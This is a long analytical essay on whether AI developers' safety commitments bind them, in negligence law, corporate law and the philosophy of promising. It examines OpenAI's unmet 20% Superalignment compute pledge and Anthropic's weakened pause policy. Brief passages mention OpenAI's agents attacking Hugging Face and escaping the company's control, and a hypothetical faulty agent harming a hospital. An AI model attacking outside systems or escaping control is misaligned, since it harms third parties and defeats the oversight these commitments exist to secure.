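Suppose five days' delay would have cost $2 million, there was a 1% chance that the agent had a fault that would do $500 million of harm, and the check catches four such faults in five. The check would have cut the expected loss from $5 million to $1 million. That saving is twice what the delay would have cost, so skipping the check was negligent. If the chance of a fault was 0.1%, the check would have saved only $400,000, and the developer would have a good defence. Juries seldom have such figures, but any estimates the developer's staff wrote down could decide the case.

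Causation may be the hardest part for the patient. She has to show that the check would probably have prevented her injury. She can do this if the check catches four faults in five, but she probably loses if it catches only one in five, however reckless the decision to skip it was. She must also show that the developer would have acted on a bad result, and the framework again helps her if it committed the developer to holding back any agent that failed.

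Her claim would be weaker if a criminal had deliberately used the model to attack the hospital. The developer would blame the criminal, though this defence would be less convincing if the missing test was meant to prevent that crime. Firms that lost only money while the hospital was shut would also struggle to win damages, because courts often refuse them in negligence for purely financial loss.

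If the framework had contained no such check and the developer had followed it perfectly, the developer would have complied with SB 53's duty to follow its framework. The patient could still win, because her claim depends on what a reasonable developer would have done.

### Undertaking to protect other people

The patient might also claim under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It applies to someone who undertakes services for another that he should recognise as necessary to protect third parties. His carelessness can make him liable for physical harm to a third party if it increased the risk, if he had taken over a duty that the recipient of the services owed the third party, or if the harm occurred because the recipient or the third party relied on him.

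The Supreme Court applied the same general idea in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the lamp working or warn them that it was out.

A developer that tests its models is doing something to protect the public, but it is mostly examining its own product, so the patient would have to argue that the developer was testing on behalf of the delivery company or the government. Many courts would also require the developer to have begun the work, so a pledge alone might not be enough. Skipping a test may not count as increasing the risk either, because courts often compare the result with what would have happened if the defendant had never offered to help. The patient's best argument is that the delivery company relied on the developer. If the company would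 have tested the agent itself, but didn't because the developer said it had already done so, her position resembles that of the sailors.

### Does liability punish careful companies?

Negligence law may discourage strict policies, much as SB 53 does, because a plaintiff can often show the jury a rule that the company broke. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs cannot use safety improvements that a company made after an accident to prove that it was negligent, partly to avoid discouraging such improvements. The rule does not cover policies that the company wrote before the accident.

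Deleting a policy gives a developer less protection than it seems to, though the worry is reasonable. The patient could still point to the rivals' tests and, after *The T.J. Hooper*, could win even if no rival ran one. A developer with no policy would have to explain why it had not thought about a danger that its competitors were writing about. Courts can also reduce the disincentive by telling juries, as the Indiana court's reasoning requires, that a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. The largest developers have less choice because California requires them to publish frameworks.

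### What may directors put before profit?

Company law concerns the people who decide whether to run the test. Directors of an ordinary American company must act in its interests and those of its stockholders, but judges rarely second-guess an informed, honest business decision. A board that held back a dangerous model to avoid lawsuits and protect the company's reputation would be fairly safe from liability.

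Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors can therefore sacrifice some profit for safety without having to claim that doing so will be profitable later. They can also favour profit, since the statute does not rank the three.

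Only stockholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A person whom a model might harm therefore has no right to enforce the purpose stated in the company's charter.

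### OpenAI's special terms

OpenAI is subject to stricter rules because a charity controls it. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary. When OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened because both supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

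After a review of more than a year, the two officials accepted a plan that left the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, with power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests, which they would usually have to balance against the public benefit.

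The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and receives its information. The California Attorney General also secured regular meetings with the company and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control or a change to the corporation's mission.

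These terms are much firmer than a published policy, but they let the committee stop a release without specifying when it must. The memorandum does not mention the Preparedness Framework, so skipping one of the framework's tests would not clearly breach the memorandum. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, called the mission-only rule a critical foundational requirement. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was more sceptical. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, said in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* that the committee needed more independence. The terms support his concern, since apart from Kolter only one member of the nonprofit's board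 has to stay off the corporation's board.

Bonta can enforce the memorandum, but the public cannot, and his own lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other laws.

### Directors who do not ask

Stockholders have another claim if directors ignore a danger altogether. *In re Caremark* (1996) was a Delaware case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. It established that directors must try in good faith to have a system that alerts them to serious problems. They can be liable if they set up no such system, or if they knowingly disregard its warnings.

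These claims usually fail because the stockholder has to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board allegedly had no committee, procedure or regular discussion devoted to food safety, the company's central risk.

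Controlling dangerous models is plausibly as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, the ice cream maker. The White House accord recommends a board committee, which would help directors show that they had a reporting system. The committee's minutes would also record what directors had heard, making it harder for them to plead ignorance. If Bonta is right about how often OpenAI lost control of its agents, a stockholder would want to know how many of those incidents were reported to the board and what it did about them.

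Delaware judges have been much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring lawbreaking than for taking bad business risks. SB 53 could matter because a large developer that departs from its framework now breaks the law. Directors who knowingly allowed that would face a greater risk of liability than directors who had merely accepted a risky launch. But the stockholder sues on the company's behalf, so any damages would normally go to the company, and the injured patient would receive nothing.

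### Musk's claim that OpenAI betrayed a charity

Elon Musk, who donated about $38 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020, sued in 2024 to enforce its founding purpose, arguing that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a business. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Courthouse News reports that she found emails about Musk's donations but no contract or gift document setting conditions, and called the merits a "toss-up". According to Fortune (2025), she indicated that the case would depend on whether his donations had created a charitable trust.

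A charitable trust is property that someone gives for a charitable purpose, intending to bind the recipient to that use. It can make a promise enforceable without a bargain, but it requires property, and a company that only posts a policy has not received any. Musk had also claimed an implied contract. When the judge made him choose, he dropped that claim in favor of unjust enrichment, a claim to recover gains that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep.

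FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* records the evidence on which Musk's case went to trial. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (By "b-corp" he meant a profit-making company with a social purpose.) The notes are striking evidence about Brockman's honesty with Musk, but Altman's reply was not obviously a promise to keep the nonprofit structure permanently. The judge also rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust.

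The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that on 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary, explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim was late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

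Musk said he would appeal, and in late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he intended to. DW reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued too late was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the finding that he had. The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. Bonta also reserved all his rights in the memorandum, so he could still go to court if he concluded that OpenAI was neglecting its charitable purpose.

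## Does publishing a safety commitment create a moral promise?

Someone who breaks a promise to a friend usually breaks no law, but the friend has a complaint that nobody else has. If a safety commitment is a promise in this moral sense, a developer that breaks it wrongs somebody, even if no court would hear the case. Philosophers disagree about why people must keep their promises, and the disagreement matters here because a company's announcement to the whole world lacks some features of a promise between two people.

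### OpenAI's 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to the effort over that period. Compute is processing power, mostly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement and were to lead the team. They ended it by inviting researchers to apply for jobs.

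The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team got its chips through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. His sources were anonymous, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

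It is unclear exactly how much OpenAI had pledged. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI could claim that it has until July 2027 to provide the rest. It had also dedicated the compute to the problem of alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could claim that alignment work elsewhere in the company counted. 20% of what it had secured by July 2023 is also a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share of its resources as it buys more chips. On the most lenient reading, OpenAI could keep its word without ever giving the Superalignment team much. But the announcement's opening paragraph mentions the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, so most readers would have expected the team to get a large part of the compute.

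### Exploiting a useful practice

The philosopher John Rawls thought that promises depend on a social practice. In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), he distinguished rules of thumb, which sum up what has usually worked and can be ignored when someone sees a better way, from rules that define a practice, such as the rules of baseball. A batter can't have a fourth strike just because the game would be better for it. Rawls thought the rules of promising also define a practice, which exists so that others can make plans. People who make a promise therefore give up the right to decide later whether to keep it by asking what would be best on the whole. They can still offer the excuses that the practice allows, for instance that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences.

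The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out Rawls's argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for following the rules of promising. The central rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless some excuse applies. Rawls's principle of fairness requires people to do their part in an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. Someone who gains from being believed and then breaks the promise therefore free-rides on everyone who keeps theirs.

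OpenAI stood to gain from being believed. A definite figure made the new team more attractive to researchers and showed the public that the company took the danger seriously, but it had these effects only because people generally expect companies to keep such pledges. If managers refused the team's requests because products would make better use of the chips, they relied on the kind of reason that Rawls rules out. His view also works well for a pledge addressed to nobody in particular, since a free rider is unfair to everyone who supports the practice.

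That is also its main weakness. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objected that a broken promise chiefly wrongs the person who received it, and Leike's researchers do seem to have had a complaint that someone who merely valued honesty did not. OpenAI also never wrote "we promise". Companies often announce investments and products in similar language, and people expect some of those plans to lapse. Rawls's rule applies only if OpenAI was making a promise and not merely announcing a plan. The precise figure and the fixed term suggest a promise. So does the context, because OpenAI had just told its readers that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and the 20% was part of its response.

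### Creating an expectation

Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) derives the duty to keep promises from what people owe to those whose expectations they deliberately raise. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, quotes Scanlon's Principle F, which has six conditions. If they all hold, the promisor must do what it led the other person to expect, unless that person consents to the promisor not doing it or there is some special justification. The table applies these conditions to a researcher who joined the Superalignment team after the announcement and to a member of the public who read it.

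| Condition | The researcher | The member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The promisor voluntarily and intentionally leads the other person to expect the act, unless that person consents to its not happening | Probably holds, since the figure appeared in a recruitment notice | Holds only in part: readers expected the spending, but hardly thought OpenAI needed their consent to change it |
| 2. The promisor knows that the other person wants to be assured of the act | Holds, because the research needs many chips | Doubtful for most readers |
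| 3. The promisor aims to give this assurance and has good reason to think it has succeeded | Probably holds, especially if managers repeated the figure in interviews | Possible, since OpenAI wanted to show that it took the danger seriously |
| 4. The other person knows that the promisor has these beliefs and intentions | Likely after any conversation about resources | Doubtful |
| 5. The promisor intends the other person to know this, and knows that they do | Likely after the same conversation | Doubtful, because OpenAI knew nothing about most of its readers |
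| 6. The other person knows that the promisor has this knowledge and intention | Likely after the same conversation | Doubtful |

According to Scanlon, speakers can avoid the obligation by saying, "This is my present intention, but of course I may change my mind." OpenAI warned that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially" and that it might not succeed, but it attached no similar warning to the 20% commitment.

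On this account, OpenAI probably made a promise to its researchers, and it could have wronged them even if they lost nothing by relying on that promise. The case that it made a promise to the public is much weaker.

David Owens doubts that expectations can explain the obligation. Suppose you will enjoy a party only if I stay away, and I tell you that the side effects of a vaccine will keep me in bed for the next two days. You can be surer of my absence than if I had said I intended to stay at home. But if the side effects never come, I am free to go to the party, perhaps after warning you. If I had told you I would stay away, I might have had to do so, even though you wanted the same assurance in both cases.

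A second problem is that, if the duty to keep a promise depends on what others expect, a developer could reduce its obligations by getting a reputation for breaking its word. Scanlon himself imagines a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to repay a loan. On this view, the friend has less of a duty to repay than an honest man would.

### Giving someone else the decision

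On a third view, a person who makes a promise hands over a decision. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very communication. Raz (2012), in *Is There a Reason to Keep Promises?*, describes the resulting reasons as content-independent, meaning that they come from the promise rather than the merits of the promised act. He also thought that a promise excludes most competing reasons from consideration. Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, defends this idea using Raz's later view that the point of promising is to give the promisee an assurance. An assurance would have little value if the promisor could reconsider whenever a better use for the promised money came up.

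On Raz's account, a company that thought it had bound itself would have set aside the promised share of chips first and divided what remained. By Kahn's account, OpenAI made the team compete for chips every quarter like any other team, and so treated the pledge as at most one consideration among several. OpenAI might answer that the pledge left the timing open, but it would then need some plan for providing the rest of the promised share later.

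Owens explains why people want promises even from those they already trust. If I promise you a lift home, you gain the authority to decide whether I must drive you. You can insist even if the walk would do you good, and you can let me off. Owens thinks people value this authority for its own sake, apart from any wish to know what will happen, so a friend who never repays his loans still owes the money. He developed the idea in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), where he argues that breaking a promise can wrong someone without harming any of her interests.

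In a review of the book, *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, Taylor (2013) agrees that people can commit such wrongs but doubts that Owens needs a special interest in authority to explain them. People follow social practices partly because others do, so they must be able to see whether others comply. The rules must therefore be fairly simple, and a simple rule will sometimes apply where following it benefits nobody. If Taylor is right, a defender of Rawls's view can also explain why an unreliable promisor still has to keep its word.

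### Who could have released the company?

On Owens's account, a promise needs a promisee who accepts it, though silence usually counts as acceptance. If OpenAI's promisees were the researchers on the Superalignment team, acceptance is easy to find. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Anyone who joined the team with that figure in mind accepted the promise at least as clearly as Leike did.

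The researchers could also have released OpenAI from its promise by agreeing that other projects needed the chips more, but by Kahn's account they kept asking for the chips. Resigning would not have released the company either, just as a lender who stops asking for repayment has not cancelled the debt.

It is a little odd that two of the promisees, Sutskever and Leike, wrote the announcement, telling the public on OpenAI's behalf what OpenAI would give their own team. The pledge could still be a promise, because the researchers were separate people with careers of their own. An employer can make promises to its staff, about pay for instance, and cannot release itself from them. OpenAI might say that a pledge to one of its own teams is only a private plan, since the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody can bind himself to himself, because he could always release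 himself. But that argument applies only to promises made to oneself, and the researchers were not the company.

The public could not have released OpenAI from its pledge, because no reader had the standing to tell the company it could keep its chips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals that might apply here. Hallie Liberto argues that a promise can bind before the promisee accepts it, even if nobody had identified the promisee when it was made. That would cover a researcher who joined in 2024, though hardly the whole of humanity. Kyle Fruh argues that people who swear oaths take on obligations without a promisee. If a public safety pledge is like an oath, OpenAI had less freedom than an ordinary promisor, since nobody could release it. But no reader could then complain, as the researchers could, that OpenAI had broken a promise to her.

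The pledge makes most sense as a promise to people who worked on or joined the team that they would have far more compute than an ordinary budget would give them. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI broke that promise, unless it had a justification it has not explained. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that Google and Meta had also split up their safety teams, and that all the companies defended this by saying safety work should happen throughout the business. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. The companies' argument might justify disbanding a team, but it does not explain why managers refused the team's requests while it still existed.

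### Can a company promise at all?

The discussion so far has treated OpenAI as a single promisor, but it is an organisation of many people, some of whom have left. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, because it can reach judgements that none of its members hold. Suppose a board will delay a model only if the danger is serious, a delay would reduce the danger, and the company can afford to wait.

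| | Is the danger serious? | Would a delay reduce it? | Can the company afford it? | Should it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose every director of an AI developer opposes delaying a model, but a majority accepts each of the three reasons that together would justify a delay. If the board votes on those reasons and follows the result, it will delay the model even though every director opposes it. List and Pettit conclude that a group cannot simply copy its members' opinions if it is to stay consistent over time. They would hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge what is at stake, and can control what it does. A developer with a board, a safety staff and the power to stop a release seems to meet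 those conditions, and such an agent can presumably make promises. Raz also allowed that institutions can have the power to bind themselves, though he thought the value of that power needed a somewhat different explanation in their case.

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez denies that a company can be morally responsible for what it does. In "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983), he argues that people are morally responsible for an act only if they bring it about through their own intentions and their own bodily movements. A company has no body, so its employees must act for it, for example by signing documents or refusing requests, and those who do so knowingly and intentionally are to blame. Velasquez also worries that blaming the company lets these employees escape blame, while shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong are punished.

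The worry that blaming a company excuses its members is fair, but List and Pettit hold that the company and its members are both responsible. They add that if only individuals could be held responsible, people could organise their work so that the group did serious harm while no individual was much to blame.

The dispute has practical consequences when executives change. On List and Pettit's view, a company's promises survive like its debts, so the company remains bound even if its new chief executive never made the promise herself. On Velasquez's view, the promise does not pass to her with the office. She would be responsible for what she did herself, for instance if she used the trust her predecessor had won while planning to break the commitment. A pause commitment could then lose much of its moral force whenever the people who made it left. Developers do not ask readers to trust them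 on those terms. OpenAI wrote "we" and named a period of four years, during which any of its leaders might have left, so List and Pettit's view better fits what readers had reason to expect.

Sam Altman led OpenAI from the time of the pledge until it disbanded the team, except for a few days in November 2023 after the board dismissed him. Velasquez would want to know who approved the 20% and whether the managers who refused the requests knew about it. If Sutskever and Leike wrote the sentence and the executives who controlled the chips never agreed to it, perhaps no single person both made the promise and broke it. List and Pettit could still say that OpenAI did both, because it published the pledge under its own name.

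### Did anyone rely on the commitments?

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, and on her view a breach wrongs only those who accepted the invitation and lost by it. People who think that safety commitments bind often argue in this way. They say that a company's commitments led employees to join it, customers to buy its products, and legislators to hold back from regulating it. Reliance can matter even without a promise, since someone who knows that others are depending on his plans ought to warn them if the plans change. Courts sometimes enforce promises on similar grounds. But the claims about employees, customers and legislators each need evidence that these people knew of the commitment, would have acted differently without it, and ended up worse off.

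Employees have the best claim, although resignations alone are weak evidence that they relied on the pledge. Fortune (2024) names several safety researchers who left OpenAI, but their departures do not show why they joined. Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leadership, joined in 2022, before it made the pledge. Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had moved to the new one, so many of the new team's members were already employees. If they relied on the pledge, they did so by staying or by changing teams. A rejected offer from another laboratory would be good evidence of this, particularly if the researcher had written at the time that she was staying for the compute. She might have lost a year of research that she could have done elsewhere.

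Former employees also had a reason to keep such evidence to themselves. Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back departing staff's vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known of the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. A researcher who thought OpenAI had broken its promise to her could still have feared losing a lot of money by saying so.

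Probably no one chose ChatGPT because of the Superalignment team's chips. But a business might choose a developer for its pause commitment, and the business's purchasing records could show this. The best evidence would be a case where the business rejected a cheaper or better model and gave the commitment as its reason. A general survey in which customers said they cared about safety would not be enough, because people often say they care about things they will not pay for.

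Evidence that the commitments influenced legislators would include bills that sponsors withdrew or weakened while citing them, or votes that changed after a company's lobbyists offered its framework as a substitute for regulation. The record so far is mixed at best. The White House still called for legislation when it announced the 2023 commitments, and California's legislature responded to the frameworks by making them compulsory. President Trump preferred self-policing, but he had been trying to override state AI laws since December 2025, nine months before the companies signed his accord, so the accord can hardly have caused his opposition. If a company persuaded a legislature to wait, the public would be harmed, and an apology to the legislators would not compensate the public for the years without a law.

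### The case for a declared policy

A developer can reply that its safety framework was a declared policy, not a promise, and that a company wrongs nobody by openly changing a declared policy. Owens discusses an example from the legal philosopher Charles Fried that supports this reply. A man sells a house but keeps the empty plot next door, where he says he intends to build a home for himself. Several years later he sells the plot to someone who builds a petrol station. The buyer of the house may be dismayed, but if the man was sincere and never undertook to build, he broke no promise. Someone who announces an intention does not have to carry it out, but he does have to be honest about it, have reasonable grounds for thinking he will carry it out, and give a warning if he changes his mind.

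Safety frameworks fit this description better than Fried's example does, because developers often say in advance that they expect to revise them, as Google DeepMind did with its first framework. A reader who knows this has received the warning that Scanlon asks for, so Principle F does not apply. A company that keeps the power to revise its rules has not handed the decision to anyone else, so Raz and Owens would find no promise either. Rawls's objection to free riding applies only to someone who has made a promise. Philosophers who disagree about why promises bind could therefore agree that most of a framework is not a promise.

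There are also good reasons not to treat every published policy as a promise. A library that changes its posted opening hours does not wrong the readers who preferred the old ones. Treating every policy as a promise would also give companies another reason to publish little, and would require developers to keep running tests that had stopped being informative.

This argument is convincing for the technical parts of a framework, such as the choice of tests, and for many of the thresholds. But it applies only to changes that the company announces in time for people to act on them. A notice that appears four weeks after a release, as California's statute seems to permit, comes too late to warn people about that release. The argument also doesn't cover a company that ignores a framework still posted on its website, because that company has not changed its policy openly.

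Executives' statements outside the framework matter too. Suppose a chief executive tells recruits and senators that the company will stop if it cannot make its models safe, and doesn't mention that it may revise the policy. A clause on the last page of the framework allowing revisions does not cancel that assurance. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments likewise committed to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Each company can amend its own framework, but doing so does not change the commitment it made to two governments and the other signatories.

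The declared-policy defence fits the 20% pledge poorly. OpenAI fixed the amount and the period, and did not say that it might reconsider either. Even if the pledge was only a plan, the company owed its researchers a warning once it knew that they would not get the chips, while they could still decide to work elsewhere. By Kahn's account, they found out when managers turned down their requests.

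## When may a developer weaken or withdraw a commitment?

Most of a safety framework is declared policy, which a company can openly change without breaking its word. Pause commitments are harder to change fairly because companies offered them as assurances about how they would behave under pressure. Several developers have weakened theirs since 2025, usually citing their competitors as the reason.

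### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as rewritten in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, but this would require little if the other developer had hardly any.

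Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules again after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company doesn't need anyone's permission to make its rules stricter, but it has more to explain if it loosens a rule that its own models have just tested.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic made the most disputed change. Its original 2023 policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this language, as Williams and Freund note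 in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing model weights, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

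Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The first is when it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk. It will then delay until it can match them. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The first may also be rare, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American developers are seldom more than a few months apart.

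The change also means that Anthropic may now go ahead when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing, whereas before it had to hold back. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy started from strict safeguards and let the company relax them if its rivals were lax. The new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but its critics had been complaining that it was no longer required to.

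### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its policy. The thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models become available before such trials end. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

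The company mainly argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Williams and Freund mention another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

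The critics' strongest reply is that people made decisions because they believed Anthropic would pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly concedes the point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that it was easy to get the impression the company was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

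A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post went further, writing that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in this way. By this account, the employees contrasted the policy with vaguer promises the company might have made and invited the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. This is one person's recollection, but it fits what Karnofsky admits. If it is accurate, Anthropic owed the people who were told this more than a revised policy.

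### Did the old policy already allow this?

Some promises contain their own exceptions. Someone who promises to drive you to the station unless it snows may stay at home if it does. Anthropic's policy had such an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund call an "escape clause". In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

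This exception does not justify the change of February 2026, because Anthropic did not claim that the exception's conditions had been met. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The man in the example may stay at home if it snows, but he cannot cancel in July because it might snow in December. Anthropic could also hardly rely on an exception in a footnote when its employees were apparently telling people that the company had bound itself.

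OpenAI's clause is fairer in this respect because the condition is public and the company commits to announcing when it uses the clause. But OpenAI's original 2023 framework had no such clause, so anyone who relied on that version could still complain about the change.

### Could anyone have released Anthropic?

Employees who joined Anthropic because of its pause commitment could give up their own claims. But, as with OpenAI's 20% pledge, nobody could release the company from the commitment on the public's behalf.

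Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Its support for a change is some evidence that profit is not the only motive. But the people who received the company's assurances did not choose the trust to represent them.

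Rewriting its policy also does not release Anthropic from its commitment in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. Anthropic sets those thresholds itself, so it may be able to argue that it is still complying. But it now describes in its policy what it thinks would keep catastrophic risks reliably low, and says it may go ahead without meeting that standard. If it does, it will have to explain why it now accepts a risk it once considered intolerable.

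### Was competition a surprise?

Circumstances sometimes change so much that it would be unreasonable to hold someone to a promise. In *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), an English court excused the owners of a music hall from hiring it out after it burned down. If they had agreed to heat the hall the following winter, a rise in the price of coal would not have excused them, because they would have accepted that risk when they made the agreement.

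Thomas Hobbes set out a similar rule in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that fear that the other side would default could cancel an agreement only if the fear arose from something new, since "that which could not hinder a man from promising" should not hinder him from performing. Anthropic already had competitors when it published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, and fifteen companies had signed the White House commitments. Anthropic's emergency exception even described a reckless competitor. The company says it also recognised at the time that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped to coordinate with governments by the time it needed them.

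A pause commitment is also of little use if a company can withdraw it because of competition. A company with no competitors would lose little by pausing and would hardly need to promise to do so. Outsiders wanted an assurance because they expected the company to face strong pressure to continue.

Anthropic's argument that risks are hard to measure is better. It says the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and few people in 2023 knew how hard the tests would be to interpret. That is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, or to require safeguards whenever the company cannot rule out a danger, as it says it has done in practice. It does not justify dropping the duty to stop when the danger is clear. The political climate is a less convincing excuse, because a company that relies on governments to act can foresee that voters may replace them.

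### Would keeping the promise make the world less safe?

Even a foreseeable change in circumstances can justify breaking a promise if keeping it would do serious harm. If Anthropic is right that the weakest developers set the pace, a pause could endanger the people it was meant to protect.

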